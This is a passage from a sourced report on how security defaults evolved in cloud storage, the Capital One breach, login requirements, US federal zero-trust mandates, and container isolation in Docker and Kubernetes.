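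The new default did not change existing buckets. A company that joined AWS in 2024 is therefore better protected, without any effort, than one that joined in 2015, although the earlier customer probably has more forgotten data. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reported that the use of public-access blocks was levelling off and that data was still leaking from public storage. Customers can now block public access across all their accounts at once, but they have to choose to do so.

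### Capital One and the over-powerful role

In March 2019 an intruder copied data about roughly 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada from Capital One, an American bank that had moved most of its applications to AWS. Capital One says most of the data came from credit card applications, but the stolen data included about 140,000 Social Security numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. The bank didn't notice the theft until July, when an outsider emailed it. The FBI caught the intruder, and according to the bank the government found no evidence that anyone had used the data for fraud.

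*A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach*, by Neto, Madnick and colleagues, reconstructs the events from court records and other public documents. The intruder exploited a badly configured firewall, a program meant to filter out hostile web traffic, and obtained the temporary credentials of the firewall's role. That role could list and copy the contents of more than 700 storage buckets, although a firewall needs little or no access to a bank's stored files to filter traffic.

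Block Public Access would not have stopped the Capital One breach, because the buckets were not public. IAM allowed the intruder's requests because they came from an identity with permission to make them. Capital One encrypted its data as standard, but acknowledged that the intruder's access had also made it possible to decrypt some of it. A narrower role would have prevented most of the damage, even with the same misconfigured firewall.

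The bank had plenty of security rules. Neto and colleagues conclude that it had applied a requirement to manage identities and credentials but had neglected the accompanying requirement of least privilege. They blame this partly on how general such rules are, since each organisation interprets them for itself and its interpretation may not be enough to stop an attack. Their evidence is indirect, and they relied partly on the bank's job advertisements to identify its own security standards. But the role could access so many buckets that their main conclusion is hard to dispute.

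In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks in the United States, fined Capital One $80 million because the bank had not assessed the risks properly before moving to the cloud and had been slow to correct the problems (OCC, 2020). It was the regulator's first significant penalty against a bank over a data breach, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020). The fine gave banks a reason to look at their cloud security, but it did not change what AWS supplied to its other customers.

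One weakness was in AWS's own design. Every server rented from AWS can query a built-in *metadata service* for facts about itself, including the temporary credentials of its role. Outsiders cannot reach this service directly, but the Capital One intruder got the bank's server to relay a request. The original version of the service answers any single request, while version 2 requires a program to open a session first, which is much harder to do by tricking a server into relaying a message.

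AWS launched version 2 as an option in November 2019, four months after Capital One disclosed the breach. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023), servers launched through the console's quick-start option began using only version 2 four years later, in November 2023, and AWS planned to make it the default for new types of server from mid-2024. Customers could still turn the old version back on.

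Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has tracked the change among its customers. Its early survey, *State of AWS Security*, found that 7% of servers enforced version 2. By 2024, its *State of Cloud Security* found that 32% did, and by 2025 the share was about half, with older servers less likely to enforce it. Customers can now require version 2 across an account, but this doesn't affect servers already running with the old version, according to AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2*.

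Datadog notes that Microsoft's and Google's clouds enforce comparable protection by default, so such a default was technically possible. AWS was more likely held back by how much software customers had already built around the first version. The breach was at most a weak forcing event. It may have hastened the safer option, but the default came about five years later and only for new equipment.

### Two-step login became compulsory

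Cloud companies went further with logins, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft now require two-step login. Amazon started in 2024 with root users, who matter most because IAM's default of denying access does not apply to them.

At Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other companies' data, an incident clearly did force the change. In 2024 intruders used stolen passwords to enter the accounts of customers who had not switched on two-step login, which Snowflake had left up to each customer. Snowflake then made two-step login the default for people signing in to new accounts.

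With some encouragement from insurers and federal rules, vendors could make a second proof of identity the default because they did not need to know anything about the customer's business. The extra step is as useful to a bakery as to a bank, and it takes users at both a few seconds. No comparable rule exists for permissions. If a vendor barred everyone from reading customer records, some employees could not do their jobs.

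Two-step login also protects only the sign-in. It would have made no difference at Capital One, where the intruder used a program's credentials and never had to log in as an employee. Programs often identify themselves with an *access key*, which is like a long password that works until somebody cancels it. In Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), 30% of IAM users, a type of AWS identity, had a key more than three years old, up from 20% in 2023. On Google's cloud the share rose from about 17% to 29%, while on Microsoft's it fell from a peak of about 17% to 13%.

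Safer alternatives exist on all three platforms. A program can use a role whose credentials expire within hours. The firewall at Capital One did, but that case shows that short-lived credentials help little if the role has too many permissions. People can sign in through their employer's central login system, and 63% of the organisations in Datadog's 2026 data used only such systems for the AWS console, up from 55% two years earlier. At the rest, at least some people still signed in with separate AWS passwords.

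### How many identities have too many permissions?

Most figures on excess permissions come from companies that sell tools for removing them, and even one company's figures can be hard to interpret. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) states that 52% of non-human identities, such as the roles and accounts that programs use, have critical excessive permissions. But a Tenable manager told Information Security Buzz that 52% of *organisations* have such identities, compared with 37% for human identities. A company where only one of a thousand non-human identities had these permissions would count fully towards the manager's figure but hardly at all towards the report's.

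The manager's version is safer to use because it is the weaker claim. Even by that version, about half of the organisations Tenable examined had at least one program with dangerous permissions it did not need. The manager also said that 49% of the identities with critical-level permissions were dormant. Removing permissions from an unused identity should be the easiest part of applying least privilege, so this suggests that many organisations never do it.

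Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) found that identity weaknesses played a material part in almost 90% of the incidents its team investigated. Identity weaknesses include stolen passwords as well as excess permissions, so the figure does not measure how many of the incidents involved excess permissions.

Some customers limit the damage with a *data perimeter*, a rule that rejects even valid credentials if the request comes from an unfamiliar account or network. This might well have stopped the copying at Capital One. According to Datadog, 55% of organisations on AWS had some form of data perimeter in 2026, up from 40% a year earlier. Most built them one storage bucket at a time. Only 2.3% used AWS's organisation-wide limits on identities' permissions to do this, although one such rule can cover many accounts.

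### Why a vendor can't ship the right permissions

AWS offers ready-made policies for common jobs, and most customers would struggle to start without them. But AWS's *Choose between managed policies and inline policies* warns that these policies "don't grant least privilege permissions". They can't, because each policy has to work for many customers. A ready-made policy for backup software cannot name the shop's "nightly" folder, so it has to cover any folder a customer might use. AWS also sometimes adds permissions to these policies, for instance when it launches a new service, and every identity with an updated policy automatically gets the new permissions.

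AWS therefore recommends that customers write their own policies, and admits that this takes time and expertise. AWS causes some of the difficulty itself. A given request needs certain permissions and no others, but *Least Privilege Calls to Amazon Web Services* found that accurate information about which ones was not available for most of the requests AWS accepts. The researchers had to work it out by experiment, for 707 types of request across five services, and published the results as a database. A vendor could supply such a list for its whole platform, because the permissions a request needs don't depend on who the customer is. The shop's administrator could use the list to find which permission a program needs to save a file, but not to decide which files the program should save.

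Customers also cannot always tell from a policy how much power it grants. Tafani-Dereeper gives the example of a harmless-looking AWS policy for using its software marketplace. The policy lets an attacker start a new server, attach a more powerful role to it and so gain control of the entire account.

Another approach is to start with broad permissions, record which ones a program uses and remove the rest. AWS has a tool that does this, but acknowledges that the approach is less secure than starting with narrow permissions, because the program has too much access during the recording. The approach also works only if the program uses every permission it needs during that period. If the shop's backup program had permission to restore the database, it might go two years without using it. A tool that considered only past use would recommend removing that permission. If the shop followed the recommendation,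 the program would be unable to restore the database in an emergency.

Permissions also tend to become broader through daily work. Saltzer and Schroeder expected people who were wrongly refused access to complain and get the mistake corrected. In the cloud this happens constantly, but the correction often grants too much. Datadog describes teams that get frustrated by repeated "access denied" errors and write looser policies to avoid delays. Granting every permission takes a minute and removes the error just as well as finding the missing one, which may take an afternoon. Unneeded permissions don't trigger error messages, so few people go back to remove them. AWS's *SEC03-BP02 Grant least privilege access* (2022) lists giving users administrator permissions by default as a common mistake.

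A fail-safe default is therefore only a starting point for permissions. Two-step login and Block Public Access protect customers who do nothing, but programs don't work until the customer grants them permissions. Everyone therefore has to change the default, usually under time pressure.

Cloud companies are now repeating some of these choices with AI services. A program that uses an AI model hosted on Microsoft's Azure can identify itself with a short-lived credential, but Azure creates long-lived keys for each new AI resource by default. Datadog found that 97% of the organisations using the service kept that default. On AWS, where customers must create the equivalent keys themselves, 17% of those using its Bedrock AI service had them. The platforms differ in other ways too, but the gap is about as large as those that defaults produced for two-step login and web encryption, though here the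 default is the less secure option.

AI services' own permissions are a separate problem. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that 18% of organisations had roles with seriously excessive permissions that AWS's AI services could take on immediately. Microsoft could fix its default keys with one decision, as Amazon did for new buckets, but the roles are harder to fix because each customer would have to work out what its AI service is supposed to do.

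## How did zero trust go from an idea to a government requirement?

Zero trust means checking every request, whatever network it comes from. It extends least privilege from one cloud account to everything an organisation runs, so organisations have the same difficulty working out who needs access to what. Despite this, the White House in January 2022 gave US federal agencies until late 2024 to meet a set of zero trust goals. In August 2026, most of the large civilian agencies still had gaps in their plans.

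### What zero trust replaces

For decades, most organisations defended their networks at the edge. A firewall separated the internal network from the internet, and remote employees connected through a VPN (virtual private network), an encrypted tunnel into the internal network. Once inside, a person or device could reach many systems with few further checks. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) compares this to an airport, where passengers go through security once and then walk freely around the departure area.

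An intruder who gets past the firewall, perhaps by taking over one employee's laptop, has the same freedom to move through the network. Security people call this lateral movement, and Rose and colleagues count it among the biggest problems federal agencies face. The network's edge has also become hard to locate, since employees work from home on their own phones and much of the data sits on rented cloud servers. Ward and Beyer made both points in *BeyondCorp* in 2014 to explain why Google was abandoning the model.

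A zero trust design assumes that an intruder is already inside the network. A request from a desk at headquarters gets the same scrutiny as one from a café, and permission to use one system does not carry over to another.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee wants to open the staff database from a company laptop. In one of the designs that Rose and colleagues describe, the request goes roughly as follows:

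1. The employee signs in. The organisation's identity system confirms who is asking and looks up that person's job and permissions.
2. The system checks the laptop: whether it belongs to the organisation, whether it has the latest updates, and whether it contains known flaws or unapproved software.
3. A *policy engine*, the software that makes the decision, compares all this with the database's own requirements. It can also take account of the time, the location, the employee's usual behaviour and reports of current attacks.
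4. The policy engine logs its decision. If the answer is yes, a second component tells a gateway in front of the database to open an encrypted connection for this laptop and this session. The database communicates only with the gateway.
5. The gateway monitors the connection while the organisation logs the activity. If the laptop starts contacting a server that attackers use, the policy engine can withdraw its permission and the gateway will cut the connection. Security staff later use the logs to improve the rules.

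The employee could equally be a program, because Rose and colleagues apply the same rules to software that requests data.

Designs differ in how often they repeat the checks. Rose and colleagues want an access decision for each session, but accept that the system may have verified the user "sometime recently" rather than immediately before it. Google (2019) set a stricter rule for its own network, where the system authenticates and authorises every request. That is closer to complete mediation as Saltzer and Schroeder defined it. But stricter checking can wear people out if it makes them sign in repeatedly. Rose and colleagues warn of this "security fatigue", which is similar to approval fatigue.

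A zero trust system usually still contains some trusted space. An old database may not work with its own gateway, so the organisation puts one gateway in front of a whole group of systems, and anyone who gets through may be able to see systems they are not permitted to use. The policy engine also cannot make up for a bad policy. A zero trust system might still have allowed the copying at Capital One, where the firewall's role was far too broad, unless it treated the firewall's unusual behaviour as a reason to refuse.

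### Google rebuilds its own network

Rose and colleagues trace the idea of zero trust to "black core", a US Defense Department plan to secure individual transactions instead of the network perimeter, and to the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs who argued publicly in 2004 against relying on the perimeter. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, named the idea "zero trust" in 2010.

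Google put the idea into practice after intruders got into its systems. *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a web page about Google's BeyondCorp project, traces the project to Operation Aurora, the 2009 attack that Google disclosed in January 2010. The company wanted every employee to be able to work from an untrusted network without a VPN. It made its internal applications reachable over the internet and based access on what it knew about the user and the device, rather than on whether they were on the office network.

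Google moved its employees in stages to a network without special privileges. According to Google's *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN, improve security*, the company needed service desks to support the move, tools to work out why the system had refused someone access, and an internal publicity campaign. Refusals matter because they lead cloud administrators to grant overly broad permissions.

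Google's migration to BeyondCorp took most of a decade. Twingate's *Google BeyondCorp* dates the start to 2011. Twingate sells a competing product and has a reason to make BeyondCorp look difficult, but Google's own publications are consistent with a long project. In September 2017, *How BeyondCorp can help businesses be more productive* (Saltonstall, 2017) still described the move away from VPNs as under way. Google's *A new approach to enterprise security*, which was online in January 2021, claimed only that "most" employees used BeyondCorp daily.

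Few organisations could have adopted zero trust faster than Google, which wrote much of its own software and had a single management that could order the change. Its incentives were also unusually good, because it had suffered the break-in itself and would benefit from the new system it paid for. A government department typically has old systems from many suppliers, and when it loses personal data, much of the harm falls on other people.

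### The OPM breach produced only a recommendation

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the US government's personnel records, disclosed that intruders had stolen data. The breach affected more than 21.5 million people, according to EPIC's *House Report Criticizes OPM Handling of Massive Data Breach Last Year* (2016). The stolen data included background investigations for security clearances and the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, which, unlike passwords, cannot be changed.

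A congressional investigation followed, and the House Oversight Committee published *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) in September 2016. Federal News Network reported that one of its 13 recommendations was for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, to adopt a zero trust model. According to OODA Loop's *In 2017, Agencies Should Expect Forced Cyber Disruption* (2016), the committee's staff had heard about Forrester's model from technology chiefs at private companies.

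No government-wide zero trust mandate followed for more than four years. A committee report cannot bind an agency, and this one came from the Republican majority's staff. Robinson noted that Democrats on the committee had already rejected parts of the report (*The final word on the OPM breach?*, 2016). The recommendation was also vague. In 2016, an agency that wanted to comply had an analyst firm's model and Google's papers about its own network, but no government document that defined zero trust or explained how to adopt it.

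OPM's most obvious failings were more basic. Biometric Update's *House oversight committee OPM breach report calls for zero trust model* quotes the committee's finding that OPM had failed to use strong multifactor login despite years of warnings from its inspector general. After putting off multifactor login for years, OPM was unlikely to redesign its whole network because a committee suggested it.

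### SolarWinds, and a standard that was ready

In August 2020, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, published the document that had been missing in 2016. Rose and colleagues' *Zero Trust Architecture* (Special Publication 800-207) defines zero trust, sets out seven principles, describes the components and lists the steps for moving an existing network to it, starting with an inventory of the people, programs and devices on the network.

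Four months later, in December 2020, investigators revealed that intruders had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software. Thousands of organisations had installed the update, including several federal agencies. Firewalls could not keep the code out because the agencies had installed it themselves with the update. Zero trust would not have kept it out either, but narrower access could have made it harder for the intruders to move on to other systems.

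President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, five months after the SolarWinds disclosure. Other serious attacks had occurred by then, including one on Microsoft's Exchange email servers, so SolarWinds was not the only cause. The order gave agencies 60 days to plan their move to zero trust, as FedScoop reported, and required the plans to include NIST's migration steps where appropriate.

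The 60-day deadline was feasible partly because NIST had already defined zero trust. Its publication gave agencies a list of steps to start from and auditors a basis for assessing the plans later. Without it, the White House would have had to wait for a definition or let each agency invent its own, and political attention might have shifted in the meantime.

This doesn't prove that the standard caused the difference between 2016 and 2021. An executive order has far more force than a committee report, and by 2021 remote work and cloud services had weakened the old model further. Besides NIST's publication, the Defense Department had its own zero trust architecture, which OMB later quoted. The standard probably affected the speed and content of the mandate more than whether there would be one.

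In an appendix to the NIST document, Rose and colleagues surveyed the market and concluded that the technology was not mature enough for widespread adoption. Agencies could plan for zero trust in 2021, but no supplier sold a complete system, and products from different companies often worked together only through proprietary connections that one company could change at will.

### What agencies had to do by 2024

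OMB turned the order into specific requirements with memorandum M-22-09, *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (Young, 2022), which gave agencies until 30 September 2024, the end of the fiscal year, to meet them. Young, then OMB's acting director, called the memorandum a starting point and not a complete guide. OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022) described the goal as "early zero trust maturity", so an agency that met the deadline would still have had further to go.

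The most demanding of the specific requirements was phishing-resistant login. Attackers can defeat ordinary two-step login cheaply and on a large scale by luring employees to a copy of the agency's login page. When an employee types in a password and the code from a text message, the attackers' software immediately enters both on the real page. Phone prompts are no safer, because an employee who believes the request is genuine will approve it.

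A phishing-resistant login method ties the user's proof of identity to the real site. With a security key that follows the WebAuthn standard, the browser passes on the address of the site requesting the login, and the key signs a response valid only for that address, so a copy of the page at another address gets nothing it can use. Young required agencies to use such methods for staff, contractors and partners and to stop accepting text-message codes, other one-time codes and phone prompts for their routine access. Agencies also had to offer the public a phishing-resistant option, but members of the public did not have to use it. Commercial defaults mostly still allow the weaker methods.

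Other requirements included:

- taking account of at least one fact about the device, as well as the user's identity, when granting access
- encrypting all web traffic inside the agency, whereas the 2015 HTTPS order had covered only services reachable from the internet
- encrypting DNS lookups wherever the technology allowed
- keeping a complete inventory of the agency's devices
- writing a plan to isolate applications from one another, so that an intruder in one could not easily reach the next

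Isolation is the item closest to the original idea of zero trust, but Young asked agencies only to make a plan for it and start carrying it out. Network redesign is slow and differs from agency to agency. Login and encryption already had mature standards, so OMB could be much more specific about them.

Young told agencies to pay for the first two years' priorities from their existing budgets or to look for other funding, such as a government fund for modernising technology.

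### How far the agencies got

In *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the zero trust plans of 22 large civilian agencies. As of August 2026, almost two years after the deadline, five agencies' planning met all the guidance GAO checked: the Departments of Transportation, Veterans Affairs and Labor, the General Services Administration, and the Social Security Administration. GAO made 40 recommendations to the other 17.

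Bracken (2026), in *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*, reports that 20 of the 22 agencies had fully developed plans, and many of the gaps concerned particular items within them. Although the headline says "adopted", GAO judged the agencies' plans, not their working systems, so whether an agency is among the five or the other 17 doesn't show how strong its controls are.

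One of GAO's checks came closer to measuring what agencies had put in place. GAO looked at whether they had documented, as required, how far zero trust had progressed on all their most valuable and sensitive systems. Thirteen had done so fully, six partly and three not at all. At the nine agencies without full documentation, managers could not say with confidence how well some of their most important systems were protected. Officials blamed shortages of staff and money, among other things.

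Agencies probably made the most progress on logins. Guidehouse, a consultancy that advises agencies on zero trust, writes that many made their earliest and most visible gains in identity, while large parts of the government remained at an early stage. Guidehouse stands to benefit if agencies have more work to do, but its account fits OMB's memorandum, which set its firmest requirements for logins.

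Weak enforcement is part of the explanation. In September 2026, Starks reported in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* that more than 75% of civilian agencies had missed a deadline for securing their cloud services under a related set of rules from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA calls its orders "binding", but the inspector general who reviewed them found that CISA had no power to make agencies comply. Agencies can therefore face few consequences for failing to meet a federal mandate.

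The zero trust mandate in the 2021 executive order has survived a change of president. In June 2025 President Trump removed some requirements that a later cybersecurity order had introduced, but Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to the government, describes the 2021 zero trust requirements as still in place in its summary *Executive Order 14028*.

### The Pentagon's longer timetable

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has a separate programme. Its requirement comes from a statute, the defence authorisation act for 2022, in which Congress ordered it to write a zero trust strategy. In April 2025 the DoD Inspector General (2025) found that the department had generally complied by producing the strategy, principles and architecture, which are also documents.

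The department set itself a "target" level for its ordinary computer systems by fiscal year 2027, which ends on 30 September 2027, and an "advanced" level by 2032. *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (Resnick, 2025) gives provisional dates of 2030 and 2033 for operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. These systems are often harder to update or add software to than office laptops.

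Less than ten months before the first deadline, important parts are missing. In November, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's shared networks, was still looking for a company to build a prototype identity system. DISA calls such a system the "critical first layer" of its zero trust design. Later that month its director, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, said the department had to standardise its architecture to keep up with changing conditions (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*).

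Progress is also uneven. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) examined 24 of the department's business computing programmes and found that four had no plan for meeting the 2027 deadline. In 2026 the chief information officer of one defence agency said that others had not moved at the same rate, MeriTalk reported.

*US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, covered a reported breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform. It is too early to call this a failure of zero trust, because that depends on how the intruders got in and which controls were in place. Experts told Bernstein that zero trust is a moving target, not an end state. That is reasonable engineering advice, but it makes it hard to tell whether anyone has met a deadline.

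### Can anyone verify "zero trust"?

Critics object that "zero trust" has become a sales label. A firewall company, a login company and a VPN company can each put it on a product, and the buyer has no simple way to tell whether the claim is true, which is the same problem used-car buyers face. Google has a commercial interest too, because it sells cloud customers a product based on BeyondCorp.

Rose and colleagues' own text supports much of the objection. They describe their seven principles as an ideal that an organisation may not fully achieve. They also found that the industry had no agreed vocabulary and wrote that measures of success had yet to be developed. NIST later tried to make the idea more concrete in *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues), a practical guide written with staff from suppliers such as AWS and Appgate. The guide gives buyers a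 worked example, which is more helpful than a slogan, but it cannot certify their own networks.

The best reply is that M-22-09 consists largely of named controls, and an inspector could test several of them directly without having to verify zero trust as a whole.

| Requirement | A test an inspector could run |
|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login for staff | Try to sign in with a text-message code or a phone prompt |
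| Encryption of internal web traffic | Request internal pages over plain HTTP |
| At least one check on the device | Use a valid account on an unknown or out-of-date laptop |
| Isolation of applications | Take over a test account in one application and try to reach others |

The first two tests give fairly clear results. The third is less conclusive, because an agency could satisfy the requirement with one trivial fact about the device. The fourth takes skill and time, and a failed attempt may only mean that the inspector missed a way through. The reply therefore works well for login and encryption but less well for isolation, which matters most once an intruder is inside.

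An agency could also pass all four tests and still give a clerk access to every personnel file. The tests show whether the system applies its rules, but somebody who knows the clerk's job has to judge whether the rules are sensible.

Even the easy tests have to be run by someone inside the agency. 18F could track encryption on the government's public websites from an ordinary internet connection, but outsiders can't see most internal logins and gateways. Congress and the public therefore have to rely on what agencies report and on occasional audits, which so far have mostly examined plans.

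## How much isolation do containers have by default?

The federal zero trust memorandum asked agencies only for a plan to isolate their applications from one another. Much of that isolation has to happen inside a single machine, where many programs run side by side in containers. A container's default protection depends on the software that starts it. Docker, which made containers popular, applies a filter by default, but Kubernetes, which most organisations use to run containers in large numbers, leaves it off.

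### What separates a container from its host

A container packages a program with the code, settings and data it needs, so the program runs the same way on a laptop as on a rented server. According to the University of Cambridge, three in four software developers use Docker.

Every operating system has a kernel, the core that controls the hardware. To open a file or send data, a program makes a *system call* to the kernel. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel, whereas containers on the same machine share the host's kernel. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (Gurramkonda, Malla and colleagues, 2026) reviewed published comparisons and found that containers generally start faster, take up less space and run many programs at almost full speed. But the boundary around a container is weaker, and a vulnerability in the host can affect every container on it, as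 Red Hat's *Kubernetes adoption, security, and market trends report 2024* (2024) notes.

Linux has several mechanisms for keeping a container apart:

- *Namespaces* determine which parts of the machine are visible to the program. A container has its own list of running programs, its own network connections and its own set of files.
- *Cgroups*, short for control groups, limit how much memory and processor time the program can use, and how many copies of itself it can start.
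- *Capabilities* divide up the powers of root, Linux's all-powerful administrator account, so that a container can have some of them without the rest.
- *Seccomp* filters system calls and refuses those on which the kernel is most open to attack or that an ordinary program has no need to make.

The mechanisms overlap on purpose. Frazelle's *Containers, Security, and Echo Chambers* gives the example of attaching a new file system, which three separate layers prevent in a Docker container. An attacker who finds a hole in one layer still has to get through the others.

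### Docker's success and its system-call filter

The idea of isolating programs is much older than Docker. Since 1979 Unix has had chroot, which makes a program treat one folder as the entire file system but still lets the program reach the network and other running programs. FreeBSD, a Unix-like system, introduced jails in 2000 to close those gaps, and Solaris and Linux later gained similar tools. Few people used any of them before Docker, according to Open Source Watch's *A Decade of Docker*. The Next Platform reported that Docker's chief executive, Scott Johnston, told journalists that benefiting from the Linux features had required a PhD in kernel engineering.

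Docker came from dotCloud, a company that ran other people's applications. dotCloud's founder first demonstrated it publicly in March 2013, as Changelog's *Docker from dotCloud is now open source* reported at the time. *How Linux Containers and Docker will change how we develop and deploy*, a Southern California Linux Expo talk abstract by Docker's makers, presented it as a way to manage the other software a program depends on and get the same result every time. Developers adopted Docker for the easy packaging, and the isolation came with it. This made Docker a control point, because its engineers could change the protection of millions of containers whose owners had never thought about system calls.

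In February 2016, Docker 1.10 began applying a seccomp filter to every container unless the user turned it off or ran the container in "privileged" mode. According to Docker's documentation, the filter is "moderately protective" and disables around 44 of more than 300 system calls.

Almost nobody would have written such a filter for themselves. In *How to use the new Docker Seccomp profiles*, Frazelle (2016), an expert who had helped to build the default filter, describes trying to make one for the Chrome browser by using Chrome for a whole day and recording its system calls. The list missed six calls, Chrome failed with a vague error, and finding the missing calls took a lot of guesswork.

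The new default could have broken people's software, so Frazelle ran every Dockerfile on GitHub, the largest public site for sharing code, under the filter and collected the errors. (A Dockerfile contains the instructions Docker follows to build a container's image, its packaged contents.) The release then went smoothly. Amazon could not have tested its block on public storage as thoroughly, because most of the scripts the block might break are private.

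In the talk *seccomp what can it do for you?*, Cormack, an engineer who worked on the filter with Frazelle, reports that most users have left it on. But for years nobody could build the text editor Emacs in a container with the filter on. The filter also broke the games service Steam and noticeably slowed programs that read and write a lot of data. People with such problems mostly turned the filter off instead of helping to fix it.

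The default also depended on who distributed Docker. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, supplied its own Docker package, which for a time lacked the filter. The bug report, Launchpad's *Docker not built with seccomp*, mentions a known attack that worked on Ubuntu's package but not on the standard one. Ubuntu has since fixed the package.

### Why Pod Security Policy failed

Kubernetes starts, stops and moves containers across a *cluster*, a group of machines that work together. In a survey by the foundation that hosts Kubernetes (CNCF, 2026), 82% of container users ran it in production, up from 66% in 2023. Kubernetes' defaults therefore matter more than Docker's for software in daily use. Cormack describes Docker as now used mostly for development, where the filter is less useful.

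One protection that did become standard fairly quickly is role-based access control, which decides who may create, change or delete things in a cluster, much as IAM does on a cloud platform. When the Kubernetes project introduced a test version in April 2017, its developers found that many clusters had been giving programs unnecessarily broad permissions by default, and narrowed them (Kubernetes, 2017). By the time the feature became stable that October, many clusters and installation tools had already switched it on by default, according to Kubernetes (2017).

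Role-based access can control who may create a *pod*, the unit in which Kubernetes runs one or more containers, but not the pod's settings. Sable (2021) explains in *PodSecurityPolicy Deprecation* that the same permission lets someone create a simple web server or a command prompt with full access to the underlying machine.

Pod Security Policy, which Kubernetes added in 2016, was meant to close the gap. Administrators wrote rules for what pods could request, and Kubernetes rejected any pod that broke them. If there were no rules, it rejected every pod. This was a fail-safe default in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, but it kept Kubernetes from turning the feature on by default. Anyone who enabled it in a working cluster without first writing policies for all the programs there would have stopped new pods from starting, and the feature had no trial mode to show which pods it would reject. A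 new cloud identity can start with no permissions because it has no work to interrupt, but Pod Security Policy was introduced to clusters that were already running programs.

PodSecurityPolicy was also hard to use safely. Sable writes that the way Kubernetes matched policies to pods confused nearly everyone who tried it, and that administrators could easily grant more permissions than they intended. Most administrators also lacked the knowledge of Linux security needed to use it well. Kubernetes' *PodSecurityPolicy* (2022) recounts that because the feature was optional, it got too little testing alongside other features and often broke. The project announced its withdrawal in April 2021 and removed it in August 2022, before it had reached a stable version.

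The replacement is much simpler, since experience had shown that most users needed only two or three policies. It has three fixed levels:

- *Privileged* allows everything.
- *Baseline* blocks the more dangerous settings but accepts a pod with ordinary ones.
- *Restricted* follows current security advice, which includes not running as root.

Administrators choose a level for each section of the cluster. They can set Kubernetes to reject pods that break the rules, or to allow them and only log the violation or show a warning, so they can now try a level before enforcing it.

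This mechanism has been on by default since version 1.23 in 2021. Sable had written that year that the replacement could eventually be active by default, and technically it is. But Kubernetes' *Enforce Pod Security Standards by Configuring the Built-in Admission Controller*, in the documentation for version 1.36 of April 2026, lists "privileged" as the default level for rejections, logs and warnings, so the mechanism runs on a new cluster but has no restrictions to apply.

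Talos Linux, an operating system built for running Kubernetes, has a stricter default. It applies the baseline level everywhere except the section that holds Kubernetes' own components, according to Sidero Labs' *Pod Security*. Talos users probably care more about security than most, so they may tolerate more inconvenience. But baseline accepts a pod's default settings, so it should not cause problems for most ordinary applications.

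By default, Kubernetes also turns off the system-call filter that Docker applies. A developer can therefore test a container on a laptop with the filter on, then send it to a production cluster that runs it without the filter. Kubernetes' *KEP-2413* (2021), titled "Enable seccomp by default", proposed changing this, but the feature became stable in 2023 only as an option that administrators must set on their machines, again because the filter might break programs. The proposal advises administrators to test their applications against the filter first, so each organisation has to repeat the kind of work that Frazelle did once for all Docker users.

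### Most images still run as root

If a Dockerfile doesn't name a user, the program inside the container runs as root. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) calls this a mild problem on its own, because most containers never face an attack that would exploit it. It becomes serious when the program handles outside content, as a browser does when it opens any website it is sent to. An attacker who takes over that program has full control of the container and may be able to reach the host.

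The host is at risk because the kernel normally treats root in a container as the same account as root on the machine. Capability limits and filters remove some of root's powers, but the account stays the same. A *user namespace* maps root in the container to an unprivileged account on the host, so a program that breaks out has few powers there.

Docker offered user namespaces in the same 2016 release as its filter, but only as an option. Kubernetes (2026) announced in April that its version was stable, ten years after the first proposal. One obstacle was that Kubernetes had to change the owner of all of a container's files before a container with a remapped account could use them, which took too long on large disks. Later versions of Linux translate the ownership when they attach the disk, so the files no longer have to be changed. User namespaces are still off by default in Kubernetes,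 but an administrator can now turn them on for a pod by adding one line to its settings, without changing the image.

Images have hardly improved. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz, 2026) scanned 52,895 images on Docker Hub, the main public library of containers, choosing those that the most people download or build on. These images accounted for 84.7% of all recorded Docker Hub downloads, and 79.1% of them set no dedicated user. *Closing the Gap* (2026) found a similar figure for companies, with 81.7% of 11,470 enterprise Dockerfiles running as root.

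An operator can override an image's user when starting the container, so the share of containers running as root may be lower. The security company Sysdig (2022) found that 76% of its customers' containers ran as root, up from 58% in its previous report. *Securing the Container Frontier* (2025), from the security vendor Wiz, reports a significant drop in the number of high-privilege pods. That may be progress, but a pod can run as root without the extra privileges that would make it "high-privilege".

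*Closing the Gap* takes its figure as a sign that developers leave security to the platform that will run the container. But Kubernetes leaves security to the administrator, and many administrators start from images that somebody else made. Cormack lists five parties that might be responsible for the filter, from the user down to the low-level program that starts the container, and concludes that most people expect someone else to solve the problem.

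| Protection | Docker's default | Kubernetes' default (version 1.36) |
|---|---|---|
| System-call filter | On since 2016 | Off |
| User namespace | Off | Off |
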